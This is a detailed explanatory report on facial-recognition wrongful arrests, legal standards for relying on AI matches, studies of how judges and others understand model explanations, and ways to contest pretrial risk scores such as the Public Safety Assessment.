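Police were looking for a man accused of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Dillon lived in Fort Myers, at the other end of the state. Waagmeester (2026), in *Florida law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect*, dates the face match to 2023 and the arrest to eight months later. Officers arrested Dillon at home in front of his wife.

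An officer named O'Connell swore the affidavit for the warrant. Dillon's lawyers allege in the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) that O'Connell already knew the following facts and left them out:

| Fact allegedly left out | What it was worth |
|---|---|
| The probe image was of low quality | Weakened the match, but did not point away from Dillon |
| A license plate database indicated that his vehicles weren't in the county around that time | Independent of the match, though he could have traveled another way |
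| The suspect was supposed to be a "regular" at the restaurant | Very hard to square with a home in Fort Myers |
| Dillon had firmly denied it | Weak alone, since guilty people also deny things |
| His distinctive physical features differed from the suspect's | Directly contradicted the identification |

If the allegations are right, the police plate search and comparison of physical features both produced reasons to doubt the match before anyone applied for a warrant. The magistrate was the next person who could have stopped the arrest, but could not weigh facts that were missing from the application. A reviewer should therefore compare the affidavit with the case file and list what the file contained on the day the officer signed. The eight-month gap also makes it hard to argue that police had no time for further inquiries.

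Angela Lipps's case shows how long a mistake can last after an arrest. US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025 while she babysat four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. The court did not dismiss the charges until December, although the bank records that cleared her already existed when police sought her arrest. She is now suing Fargo and a detective for $10 million.

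CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. That count includes only the cases that came to light, and calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many arrests followed face matches.

### Whether a match alone can justify an arrest

In the United States, police need probable cause to arrest someone, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the suspect committed a crime. In *Osorio v. Kilmer*, the Kentucky case over a check fraud arrest, Judge S. Chad Meredith held on November 6, 2026 that an uncorroborated AI identification is not enough for probable cause. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Alain Vizcay Osorio showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the check.

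The detective, Ryan Kilmer, denied wrongdoing and argued that Osorio had not shown a breach of clearly established law. Qualified immunity protects officials from being sued for conduct that clearly established law did not forbid, but Meredith refused to grant it at this stage, ID Tech reports. He also found "good reason" to believe that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he had identified Osorio. A warrant does not necessarily protect an officer who obtained it by leaving out important facts, and Dillon's lawyers make the same argument in Florida.

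The ruling comes from one federal trial judge, so it does not bind other courts. But it should not have surprised police in Kentucky. According to Osorio's complaint, Kilmer's own department allows face recognition only as a source of leads. A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) states that the process does not by itself establish probable cause for an arrest or a search warrant.

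Courts don't always rule for the defendant. In Ohio, police investigating a fatal shooting in February 2024 used a face search to get a search warrant. A trial judge excluded the resulting evidence, but an appeals court reversed that decision. ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025) compares a face match to an anonymous informant's tip, which is also insufficient alone. Defense lawyers' groups continued the dispute in 2026 with the brief in NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026). They argue that the detective told the judge only that police had "received an identification", although the search had returned "multiple photos of multiple people" and came with a warning that it was only a lead.

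The phrase "received an identification" is worth looking for in any warrant application, because it could describe either a face recognition match or a witness who has known the suspect for 20 years. New Jersey legislators are considering a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

### The AI Act's rules on face searches

The EU's AI Act treats live and retrospective searches differently. Since February 2025, it has banned police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in certain serious crimes. It also bans AI systems that create or expand face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras, but that ban doesn't necessarily make every search of a database already built this way unlawful.

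The rules for retrospective searches apply from December 2027. Under Article 26, police who use the technology to look for a particular suspect or convicted person need approval beforehand or within 48 hours. Approval must come from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and can be reviewed by a court. If the court or authority refuses, police must stop and delete the data connected with the search. Police don't need approval for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the crime. The searches that led to Williams, Lipps and Dillon all began with an unknown face, so this exception could well cover similar searches in Europe.

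Article 26 also forbids police from making a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the output of a retrospective search. This resembles the Kentucky ruling and likewise leaves open how much else police need. Article 14 adds that at least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border agencies where it would be disproportionate. Two officers could meet that requirement by comparing the same two photographs, and both could be misled by the same resemblance.

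## What judges, officers and affected people take from explanations

A faithful explanation helps little if its reader misunderstands or ignores it. Yacoby and colleagues showed counterfactual explanations for the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to eight sitting US state judges and observed both reactions.

### Eight judges and a hypothetical record

The judges came from two states and had an average of 16 years on the bench. All worked in courts that used the PSA without explanations. Each judge spent about an hour on a video call, thinking aloud while working through invented cases modeled on real ones from an Iowa county. For each case, the judge read the charge, the risk factors and the PSA's recommendation, then made a decision about release. The researchers then showed the judge which single changes to the defendant's record would have led to a stricter or more lenient recommendation,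 and asked whether the judge wanted to revise the decision.

The judges had completed a tutorial and answered practice questions, but they still mistook the hypothetical changes for facts. One saw what the PSA would have recommended for a man if he had missed one hearing instead of two, and concluded that he had missed only one. Another saw changes in both directions and asked, "Is he the less one or is he the more one?" Some treated a hypothetical pending charge as real, and one wanted to know what it was for. In a real hearing, a judge who made this mistake could jail someone because of a conviction the person doesn't have.

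When the researchers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges stopped considering the hypothetical changes. One asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?"

After four interviews, the researchers added a live presentation to coach the other four judges on what the changes meant and how they might use them. For example, a judge who thought the difference between ages 22 and 23 was unimportant could see what the PSA would have recommended for a 23-year-old. These judges could explain the idea back to the researchers, but they ignored it when they considered actual cases. No judge who understood the explanations changed a decision because of them in either round.

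Yacoby and colleagues suggest that legal training is responsible. Judges often reason about what would have happened otherwise, as when they ask in a negligence case whether the victim would still have been hurt if the driver had stopped at the red light. There, they imagine a change to what the driver did in the case before the court. A counterfactual explanation for the PSA instead changes the defendant's past record to show how the tool works, which to a judge looks like a question about a different defendant.

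This account is plausible, but the study did not test it. The screen layout or the short training could also explain the confusion. Eight judges are too few to rule out that some judges would use such explanations. If a quarter of all judges would change a decision because of an explanation like this, a random sample of eight would include none of them 10% of the time. This sample was not random, and no real defendant's freedom was at stake.

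One judge did see a use for the explanations. If a single small change moved the recommendation several steps, this judge would ask why the tool was so sensitive. At the hearing, the judge might also ask about a factor that decided the recommendation, such as an old missed court date for someone who had since been through treatment.

### What people wrongly infer

People without legal training also misread explanations. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Participants usually understood what an explanation showed, but when they wanted to know something it did not show, they tended to guess without realizing it. Seven of the nine assumed that the inputs named in a counterfactual were the ones that had mattered most.

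The defendant who scored 70 because of a missed court date and a pending charge could easily make this mistake. If the court told her only that she would not have been high risk without the charge, she might conclude that the charge mattered most, even though removing the missed date would lower her score more.

Seeing several explanations side by side did not reliably correct the participants' mistakes. Participants often kept their first interpretation and took any agreement between the explanations as confirmation.

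Xuan and colleagues then tested two remedies online with 316 people. Each participant saw either a feature attribution chart or a curve showing how an applicant's score would change with one input. Some also practiced with a chatbot, which they could not use during the test. The correct answer to six of the ten test questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the share of those six questions that participants got right.

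| Help during practice | Attribution chart | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| A brief note on what the explanation shows | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| A chatbot that also pointed out when a question went beyond the explanation | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| A chatbot that did this and offered another explanation that could answer the question | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who used the fuller chatbot also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, which counts against the possibility that the chatbots simply taught people to choose "cannot tell" more often. These users still missed more than a third of the explanation's limits.

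### Whether a more faithful explanation is easier to understand

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand a model better when its explanations are more faithful. They asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify wavy lines. A peak in one part of the line meant class A and a valley meant class B, but random bumps elsewhere made that part hard to find. As the explanation, some participants saw a highlight over exactly the right part, while others saw one that the researchers had moved partly off target. Each participant made 20 practice predictions with feedback and 20 test predictions without it, and guessing would be right half the time.

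| Overlap with the right part | Correct predictions | People who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Predictions were clearly worse at 70% overlap than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test predictions right, and only 12 of those 23 described the rule correctly.

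People were also poor judges of their own understanding. At 70% overlap, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, though none of them got more than 15 predictions right. With perfect highlighting, 59% agreed.

Baer and colleagues designed an artificial task in which nobody could use prior knowledge, whereas a detective reading an explanation of a risk score knows something about criminal records. Still, a reviewer should not accept an official's statement that an explanation was clear as evidence that the official understood it. It is better to ask the official a question with a checkable answer, such as what the score would have been without a missed court date.

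### Confidence without better decisions

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of the Shapley value and tested them on people reviewing cases. The 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews across five datasets. In each review, the participant saw a case and a model's score, with either no explanation or one type of explanation. They then judged whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence.

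No version of the explanation reliably made participants more accurate, but three versions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by roughly half. Participants were much more likely to be wrong when the model's score was further from the truth, and the explanations did not prevent this.

The researchers also compared these results with standard computer tests of explanation quality. Good scores did not predict that participants would find an explanation clear or feel confident in their decision. The version that scored best on one common test of faithfulness was the least clear to participants. A vendor's benchmark results are therefore weak evidence of whether an explanation will help the people who must use it.

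These results come from risk and fraud data, not police work, and most of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software. The accuracy estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. Higher confidence could make participants less likely to look for a mistake, though it does not prove that they deferred to the model more often.

### When an explanation can improve a decision

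Explanations sometimes help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalyzed two earlier experiments. In one, people used a model's prediction to help them judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Highlighting the words that influenced the model raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and showing them similar reviews raised it by about 8. In the other experiment, people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative, and the effect of explanations ranged from a 2-point drop in accuracy to a 1-point gain.

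Guo and colleagues explain the difference by asking how much useful information people were missing. An explanation is calculated from the inputs and the model's output. Someone who already made perfect use of the inputs would learn nothing more from it about the right answer. An explanation can therefore improve accuracy only by helping people use information that they would otherwise overlook or misjudge. The room for improvement is:

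room for improvement = R(file) − R(unaided)

R(file) is the best accuracy anyone could achieve using everything in the file. R(unaided) is the best accuracy anyone could achieve using only the decisions officials made without the explanation. Suppose R(file) is 80% for a set of passenger alerts. If R(unaided) is 78%, even an ideal explanation could add only 2 points, but if it is 60%, an explanation could add up to 20. An agency can estimate both figures from past cases with known outcomes before it buys an explanation tool.

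People are poor at spotting fake reviews, so they had a lot to gain from explanations. They learned little from explanations of whether a review was positive, because most people can already tell.

In the fake-review experiment, highlighting random words also made people about 7 points more accurate, although random highlights contain no information about the model or the review. Any highlighting may have made people trust the model more, and *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites the experiment as evidence of this. Extra trust raises accuracy when the model is better than the person, but in a disputed case the model may be wrong.

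The calculation also leaves out what the affected person knows. An explanation that gives an official no new information may still prompt a defendant to mention that she was in the hospital on the day of the hearing. Guo and colleagues accept that an explanation with little information can be valuable if it helps people use what they already know.

### Judges and lawyers

Lawyers work with facts, evidence and arguments rather than charts of points. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes earlier studies in which lawyers saw passages that marked the words with the most influence on a model. The lawyers were unsure how to interpret the marks. Tax lawyers likewise found technical explanations unlike anything they normally used.

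Like Babic and colleagues, Górski would rather give people a justification. Górski compares a credit score to an expert's opinion, which a Polish court often follows, although the court cannot justify its ruling merely by saying that an expert decided the matter. Górski would hold a bank that relies on a credit score to the same standard. It would be at least as reasonable to expect the same of a judge who relies on a risk score.

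A lawyer can often turn a counterfactual into an ordinary legal argument. If the lawyer says, "One fewer missed hearing would change the recommendation," the judge can reply that there was no such change. The lawyer can instead say, "The court record shows that my client was in custody that day, so the score should not count this hearing." The judge can decide that question of fact, and rerunning the score without the hearing shows whether it changes the recommendation. Nobody has tested this wording on the eight judges, but it avoids the hypothetical defendant who confused them.

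Judges' accounts of how they use a score are weak evidence of its influence. Several of the eight judges said they concentrated on the facts of the case, but some of them also described deferring to the PSA. One accepted its recommendation when the scores were very high or very low. Another believed judges had been asked to follow the recommendations, although they had learned in training that the final decision was theirs. A reviewer should compare a judge's account with the written order and with the judge's decisions in similar cases.

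### Officers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Green describes two forms. In an error of omission, an officer fails to act because the system gave no alert. In an error of commission, an officer follows the system even though it is wrong and other evidence contradicts it.

Green cites a study in which London police using live face recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training can reduce automation bias, but Green reports that the bias persists even after people receive training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

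Time pressure is likely to make checking harder. A border officer may have a few minutes for an alert, and reading an explanation uses some of that time. In the fraud study, explanations did not reliably speed up reviews, and one version made the typical review about 16% longer without making it more accurate.

A more promising approach is to have officers make a preliminary judgment before they see the output. Green cites experiments in which this improved the decisions people made with an algorithm. In the Brussels example, the unit officer would have read the booking and written down any grounds for suspicion before seeing the alert. The reviewer could then compare the two entries to see what the alert added. But the officer would also have to read some bookings that had caused no alert. Otherwise, receiving a booking would reveal that the software had flagged it.

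A reviewer can check the file of a past decision for signs of automation bias, such as an officer repeating the model's inputs as reasons or not addressing contradictory evidence. Neither sign proves automation bias, because a careless officer might have made the same mistake without a computer.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Governments often defend using an algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasized human discretion, and seven required oversight to be "meaningful". All three approaches depend on people being able to recognize when an algorithm is wrong.

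Green argues that most of the evidence shows people can't reliably judge algorithmic advice. They tend to reject good advice and accept bad advice. US judges often override recommendations to release defendants, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations do not solve the problem, because they can also increase trust in wrong outputs.

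Green also finds a contradiction in the *Loomis* ruling, which allowed judges to consider risk scores if they had independent reasons for the sentence. Scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so a score that merely supports a sentence the judge would have imposed anyway serves no purpose.

Oversight can also put the blame on the wrong people. After Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit, the technology vendors blamed how police had used the facial recognition system. The police chief blamed the investigation and said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". Green argues that the chief and the vendors had chosen to deploy the system, while the officers who took the blame had little control over its design.

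Green acknowledges a counterexample, in which staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their child welfare tool's errors. Many of the other findings come from experiments with members of the public rather than officials. It is also difficult to tell when a judge's override is a mistake, since a judge may legitimately consider things that a risk score leaves out. But these objections are reasons to test whether a particular group of officials can catch errors, not to assume that they can.

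Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable, with good evidence that it improves officials' decisions and that any human checks work. The agency would publish this justification and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed it and given approval.

This would come too late for someone already challenging a decision, but a reviewer can still ask the agency for the same evidence. For example, the agency could mix 50 alerts known to be false into its officers' normal work. If the officers forwarded 45 of them, the agency could hardly cite their check as a reason to trust an alert.

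### Affected people

Someone challenging a decision mainly needs to know what to dispute, so they have to see the record entries used to produce the algorithm's output. A chart showing that "court history" added 35 points is less useful than the date of the hearing the court says they missed.

Explanations can also shift blame onto the people they are supposed to help. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that an explanation can create a false impression that people control what an algorithm decides about them. Others may then hold those people responsible for the result, and designers could exploit this to avoid responsibility.

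"You would not have been high risk if you had attended your hearing" sounds as though the defendant caused her own high score, but the court may be at fault if it sent the notice to an old address. "The score counted a missed hearing on January 12" gives her the same fact to check without suggesting that she is to blame.

Lima and colleagues make a conceptual argument and do not measure how often explanations shift blame in this way. Still, an agency can easily reduce the risk by separating what a person can dispute now from advice on how to get a better score in future. Advice such as "attend all your hearings" offers recourse, but it does not help someone whose record is wrong.

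### What a plain-language explanation should contain

Górski endorses a list from European data protection guidance that covers the types of data used, why they are relevant, how the system builds a profile from them, and how that profile affects the decision. The list is not based on tests with readers, and someone disputing a particular decision needs more specific information. The table lists seven parts of an explanation for someone in that position and shows whether the studies described here tested them.

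| Part | Tested? |
|---|---|
| What the official decided, and what part the output played | No |
| The entries that the model used, with dates and sources | No |
| Which corrections would have changed the output | Yes, with eight judges, who at first took the changes for facts |
| What the explanation does not show | Yes, with members of the public, and it helped |
| Where to find the missing information | Yes, in combination with stating the limits, and it helped further |
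| The official's own reasons | No |
| How to challenge the decision, what evidence to send and by when | No |

The successful tests used a chatbot that answered people's questions about credit applications. A printed paragraph about a criminal case might work less well.

For the defendant who scored 70, a letter could read:

> On March 3, Judge Lee ordered you to report to the supervision office every week. The judge considered a computer score that rated you high risk, and also gave other reasons, which are in the attached order. The score used two entries from your court record: a missed hearing on January 12 and a pending charge. We ran the same software again and found that removing either entry would have meant you were not rated high risk. We have not changed your record. This test does not show that the entries are correct, or that the judge would have made a different order. If an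 entry is wrong, or you did not receive notice of the hearing, you can ask the court by April 2 to review the order. You can include any proof you have, such as a letter showing your address in January.

An agency should test a letter like this before relying on it. It could give volunteers a case file with one false entry, give half of them the new letter and half the agency's usual one, and ask them all to write a challenge. The agency should compare how many people in each group disputed the false entry, because asking whether they found the letter clear would not show whether they could use it.

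## Evidence that justifies overturning a decision

A defendant who reads such a letter and finds a false entry still has to get the order changed. Some evidence should be enough to change the order, while other evidence should only persuade the court to review it.

### Contestability and recourse

Contestability is a person's ability to challenge a past decision as wrong and have it revoked. Recourse, by contrast, is a person's ability to get a better decision in future by changing their own circumstances, and someone who seeks it accepts the original decision.

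The philosophers Alice Huang and Thomas Grote point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that giving people advice and supporting complaints of discrimination require different information. Advice is useful only if it concerns something a person can change, such as work experience, while a complaint of discrimination usually concerns something they can't, such as race. An agency that gives everyone a single counterfactual therefore can't serve both purposes.

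Recourse, meaning advice on what to change to get a different decision, does little for someone jailed by mistake. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a person's age, current charge and past dealings with the courts, which Yacoby and colleagues call static information. A detained man can't change his past, and waiting doesn't help, because staff count age and missed hearings as of the date of arrest under the scoring manual from APPR, the initiative that supports courts using the PSA. His scores stay the same even if he turns 23 in jail. Advice would not have helped Angela Lipps either, whom police connected to a fraud by her face.

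### Enough to start a review, and enough to overturn

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards of evidence. Information meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, so that the agency ought to review the decision. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to justify reversing the decision. How much evidence is enough depends on the law and the institution.

In the Lipps case, a home address more than 1,000 miles from the crimes should have met the triggering standard, but it could not clear her because she could have traveled. Bank records placing her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes met the overturn standard.

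An agency should not require evidence strong enough to overturn a decision before it agrees to review that decision. The agency usually holds the logs, the model and the case file, so the person affected may need the review to get that evidence.

### What makes a decision correct

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, set out which evidence should overturn a decision. They start by separating three decisions, here applied to a court that wants to know whether a woman will miss her hearing:

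normatively correct decision: "high risk" if y = 1

epistemically correct decision: "high risk" if p(x) > τ

actual decision: "high risk" if p̂(x̃) > τ

The outcome y is 1 if the defendant would miss the hearing and 0 if she would attend. Her true record is x, and p(x) is the real probability that someone with that record misses court. The threshold τ is the level of risk at which the court applies the label. The court has only x̃, the record in its database, and p̂, the model's estimate of p.

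"Normative" here refers to the agency's own aim, whether or not that aim is good, and "epistemic" means relating to knowledge. Suppose the threshold for a high-risk rating is 50%, and 60% of people with the woman's record miss court. Rating her high risk is then epistemically correct. If she would have attended, the rating is still normatively incorrect, because the court did not want to label people who would attend as high risk.

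Freiesleben and colleagues then rank challenges by strength, with the strongest at the top:

| Level | What the challenger can show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about this person | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is wrong for this person's true record | Wrong input values, predictive multiplicity |
| Somewhere contestability | The decision would be wrong for some record close to this one | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a sound rule |
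| Somewhere inaccuracy | The estimated probability is wrong for some record close to this one | A LIME result that conflicts with a sound rule |

They argue that only the top two levels justify overturning a decision.

### Why an odd explanation is not enough

People often judge an explanation by rules of thumb. They expect similar people to get the same result, a worse record to bring a higher risk score, and certain facts to settle a case. An explanation that breaks one of these rules looks to them like proof of a mistake.

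Freiesleben and colleagues found that their model, using German credit data, rejected an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. Asking for more money should not improve anyone's chances, so the model is clearly wrong somewhere. But the rejection may have been right and the acceptance a mistake.

The same thing can happen with a risk score, as in this example adapted from their counterexamples. Each defendant has a single number, x, equal to their true probability of missing court. Defendants with x above 0.5 should be rated high risk, but the model estimates the risk as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise.

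| Method | Defendant's x | Model's estimate | What looks wrong | Where the mistake is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.70 | 0.60 | Someone very similar, at 0.76, gets 0.48 and avoids the label | At 0.76, where the label should apply |
| LIME | 0.60 | 0.80 | A higher x lowers the estimate | In the estimates, though every label between 0.5 and 0.7 is right |
| Anchor | 0.55 | 0.90 | Any x between 0.25 and 0.75 guarantees the label, although it should not apply below 0.5 | At 0.49, for example |

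All three defendants have found a real fault in the model, but the model still labeled all three correctly. Most models make mistakes somewhere, so a mistake in a similar case is weak evidence about the disputed decision. It may be a good reason to start a review, especially if the mistake involves a record almost identical to the defendant's.

The scoring rule itself may also be wrong. The Public Safety Assessment adds two points to the new-arrest total of a 22-year-old and none to that of a 23-year-old. A man arrested the day before his 23rd birthday might find this absurd, but the tool's designers chose that cutoff, so his complaint is about the rule rather than a mistake in applying it.

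Discrimination is an exception. Huang and Grote argue that "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" can be enough to contest a decision, even if some smaller change would also have altered the result. The person doesn't have to show that the model misjudged their abilities, because race should not have affected the result. This does not contradict Freiesleben and colleagues, who set ethical challenges aside.

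### Correcting a Public Safety Assessment by hand

A wrong input value is the simplest ground for overturning a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues require that the person prove the true value and that the corrected record lead to a different decision. They assume the model is right about the corrected record, and an agency can hardly dispute that assumption while it still uses the model.

Suppose a man of 30 is arrested for a nonviolent offense. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanor conviction, and has never been sentenced to incarceration. His record shows three missed hearings, two of them in the past two years. He arrived late for one of those two, after the judge had issued a warrant, and the judge withdrew it that afternoon. APPR tells staff not to count a missed hearing if the court withdrew the warrant the same day.

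APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) state that every assessment report must show the results for all nine factors, so his lawyer can see that staff counted two recent missed hearings. The lawyer can then redo the sums with the published points:

| Factor | Missed hearing, as recorded | Missed hearing, corrected | New arrest, as recorded | New arrest, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pending charge | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
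| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Missed hearings in past two years (two, corrected to one) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Missed hearing more than two years ago | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| **Total points** | **7** | **5** | **6** | **5** |
| **Score from 1 to 6** | **6** | **5** | **4** | **4** |

The new-arrest score stays at 4 because APPR gives the same score for five points as for six. His violent-arrest total is 2 either way, too low for a flag.

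Whether the recommendation changes depends on the state and the charge. Under New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), a 6 on either scale normally leads to "No Release Recommended". Arizona Courts' *PSA Decision Making Framework* (2015) instead adds the two scores, so the correction lowers his total from 10 to 9, and both totals normally fall in the strictest band. If no special rule for his charge applies, the results are:

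| Place and charge | As recorded | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, indictable offense (the more serious kind) | No release recommended | Release at monitoring level 3 |
| New Jersey, lesser offense without domestic violence | Release at monitoring level 3 | No change |
| Arizona, felony | Maximum conditions if released | No change |
| Arizona, misdemeanor | Maximum conditions if released | Release at level III |

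In the first row, removing one withdrawn warrant changes the recommendation from keeping him in jail to one phone contact and one meeting every two weeks. That is strong evidence for a new decision. In the second and third rows, the record still needs correcting, but the mistake did not affect the recommendation. The mistake might have affected the judge, who also saw the scores and may have reacted to a 6.

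The lawyer's arithmetic is evidence of the mistake, but it doesn't replace the official score. APPR prohibits staff from calculating scores by hand, so the lawyer should ask them to correct the entry and rerun the automated tool. The judge must then decide whether the new recommendation warrants a new order.

### The same correction in a black box

Now suppose the county uses a black-box model, which rated the man's risk at 0.74, above the threshold of 0.70. He can still prove that the judge withdrew the warrant, but he can't work out how that affects his score.

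Someone with the original model and the man's stored record has to find and correct every input that the warrant affected, then rerun the model. The model might use the number of missed hearings, the number of warrants and the days since the last missed hearing. If a technician corrects only the number of missed hearings, the record shows more warrants than missed hearings, and the new score may be meaningless.

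If the fully corrected record scores 0.66, he has the same evidence as in New Jersey. If it scores 0.71, the label stays. If the vendor refuses to score the corrected record, he has proved a mistake but can't show that it affected the label. Glenn Rodríguez's challenge stalled at this point.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose "what-if access", which would let people see the data an agency used about them and test the model on a limited set of other inputs.

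### Ten models that disagree

An agency can train equally well-supported models that disagree about the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. The disagreement may come from something as arbitrary as the random number used to start training.

Suppose a county trains ten equally accurate models on the same data, and six of them rate a detained woman high risk. The county happens to use one of the six. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if her data are correct:

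probability that a model from this process is wrong about her ≥ the smaller of (share rating her high, share rating her low)

If we treat the ten models as a fair sample, the share of models in the minority is 0.4. Four of the ten are wrong if her record warrants the label, and six are wrong if it doesn't, so a model picked at random from the ten has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her.

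The 40% figure describes a random pick, before anyone knows what the chosen model will return. It is not the chance that her actual rating is wrong. The county's model rated her high risk. If her record warrants that rating, the model is right and the four that disagree are wrong, but the count alone can't show how likely that is.

A reviewer should look at the models' scores as well as the count of how many fall on each side of the threshold. If the threshold is 0.70 and all ten scores are between 0.68 and 0.72, the models nearly agree on her risk, and she is a borderline case. If the scores range from 0.35 to 0.95, the county has little idea how risky she is. Both sets could produce the same six-to-four split, but the wide range is a better reason to disregard the score altogether.

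Six out of ten should be enough for a review but not, by itself, for release. If the judge detained her mainly because of the label, the judge should decide again without it, because a different random number could have removed it. If the judge relied on evidence that she had threatened a witness, the order may still be justified. Freiesleben and colleagues give multiplicity more weight. They think it can be enough for reversal unless the agency has good reason to think its model is better than the others.

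An agency could decide in advance to apply the label only when, say, 95 of 100 models agree. Setting that threshold means choosing how many people to jail on weak evidence, so officials should do it publicly.

Ten models are also too few for a good estimate. If six of ten rate her high risk, the share among all the models the county could have trained could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend drawing the models at random and without reference to the person's data, which would stop the county from picking models that agree with its rating. Even unanimous agreement would not prove the rating right. If a courthouse recorded canceled hearings as missed, every model trained on its data could repeat the mistake.

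### Facts the model never had

Overruling evidence consists of facts the model did not take into account that would overturn the decision if considered. Freiesleben and colleagues define it by comparing two decisions:

decision based on x ≠ decision based on x and e

Here x is the record the model used and e is the new evidence. A person can offer overruling evidence and still accept that the record is correct and that the model handled it properly.

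The PSA's scoring rules show the difference between a wrong input and a correct one that needs context. Staff must not count a hearing that someone missed while in jail, so a jail log changes the score. They must count a hearing missed while in the hospital, although APPR says they can tell the judge about the hospital stay. A hospital record therefore leaves the score unchanged but gives the judge a reason to put less weight on it. The same applies when a summons went to an old address, since staff count the missed hearing even without proof that the person received the summons.

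Freiesleben and colleagues base their argument on the principle of total evidence, which holds that people should use all the evidence available. They offer a proof that an ideal model with more information makes no more wrong decisions on average than an ideal model with less. This is guaranteed for the total number of mistakes only when the decision threshold is 50%. A court that sets a 90% threshold, for example, treats wrongly labeling someone as much worse than missing someone. Extra information could then lead to more mistakes in total, as long as fewer people are wrongly labeled. The principle still holds if the court weighs mistakes by their seriousness.

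Nobody has a model that can calculate the effect of a hospital record, so the person has to explain why it matters and the official has to judge how much. Judges do this routinely, and APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* advises them to consider information from the defense and the person's life circumstances.

Officials should be especially willing to consider evidence against a score when the model is weak. Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) found that the PSA's missed-hearing scores in that South Dakota county did not distinguish people more likely to miss court from people less likely to. The scores also predicted outcomes better for white people than for Native American people. For a judge there, a hospital record would be stronger evidence than the score.

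Overruling evidence is usually the closest anyone can get to showing that a risk prediction about them was wrong. If a court keeps a woman in jail until her hearing, it can't observe whether she would have attended on her own. A face match concerns something that has already happened, so outside evidence can show whether it was correct. A wrongly identified person therefore has a better chance of reaching the highest level of contestability than someone given a wrong risk score.

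### What a single counterfactual misses

Huang and Grote use invented cases to show what a single counterfactual can leave out. Agencies may prefer to provide only one because it is easy to produce and read.

Aisha's bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the mistake only if it happened to mention that ratio. Showing her the whole record would be simpler and more reliable.

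Yaojun gets a high-risk prediction for chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that he is vegan. The pattern is sensible because vegan diets often contain less iron, but it doesn't fit Yaojun, who has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual explanation helps him only if he knows enough medicine to recognize that he is an exception. Similarly, a defendant who learns that a missed hearing raised her score may not realize it is relevant that she was in the hospital when she missed it.

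Discrimination can depend on a combination of characteristics. Changing only a woman's race or only her sex might not alter the result, even though changing both would. Five yes-or-no characteristics give 31 combinations of changes to check, and the agency chooses which results the woman sees.

### Letting people query the model

Huang and Grote propose letting affected people test their own suspicions on the model a limited number of times. This would stop the agency from showing only harmless counterfactuals and would use what people know about their own lives. Because many people won't know what to ask, the proposal includes help from case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge. In criminal cases, a public defender's office could provide that help.

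They suggest using the queries either to test the most likely explanation first or to cover as many different possibilities as possible. A man who disputes one warrant should start with the warrant, while someone who suspects discrimination but doesn't know what kind should spread the queries out.

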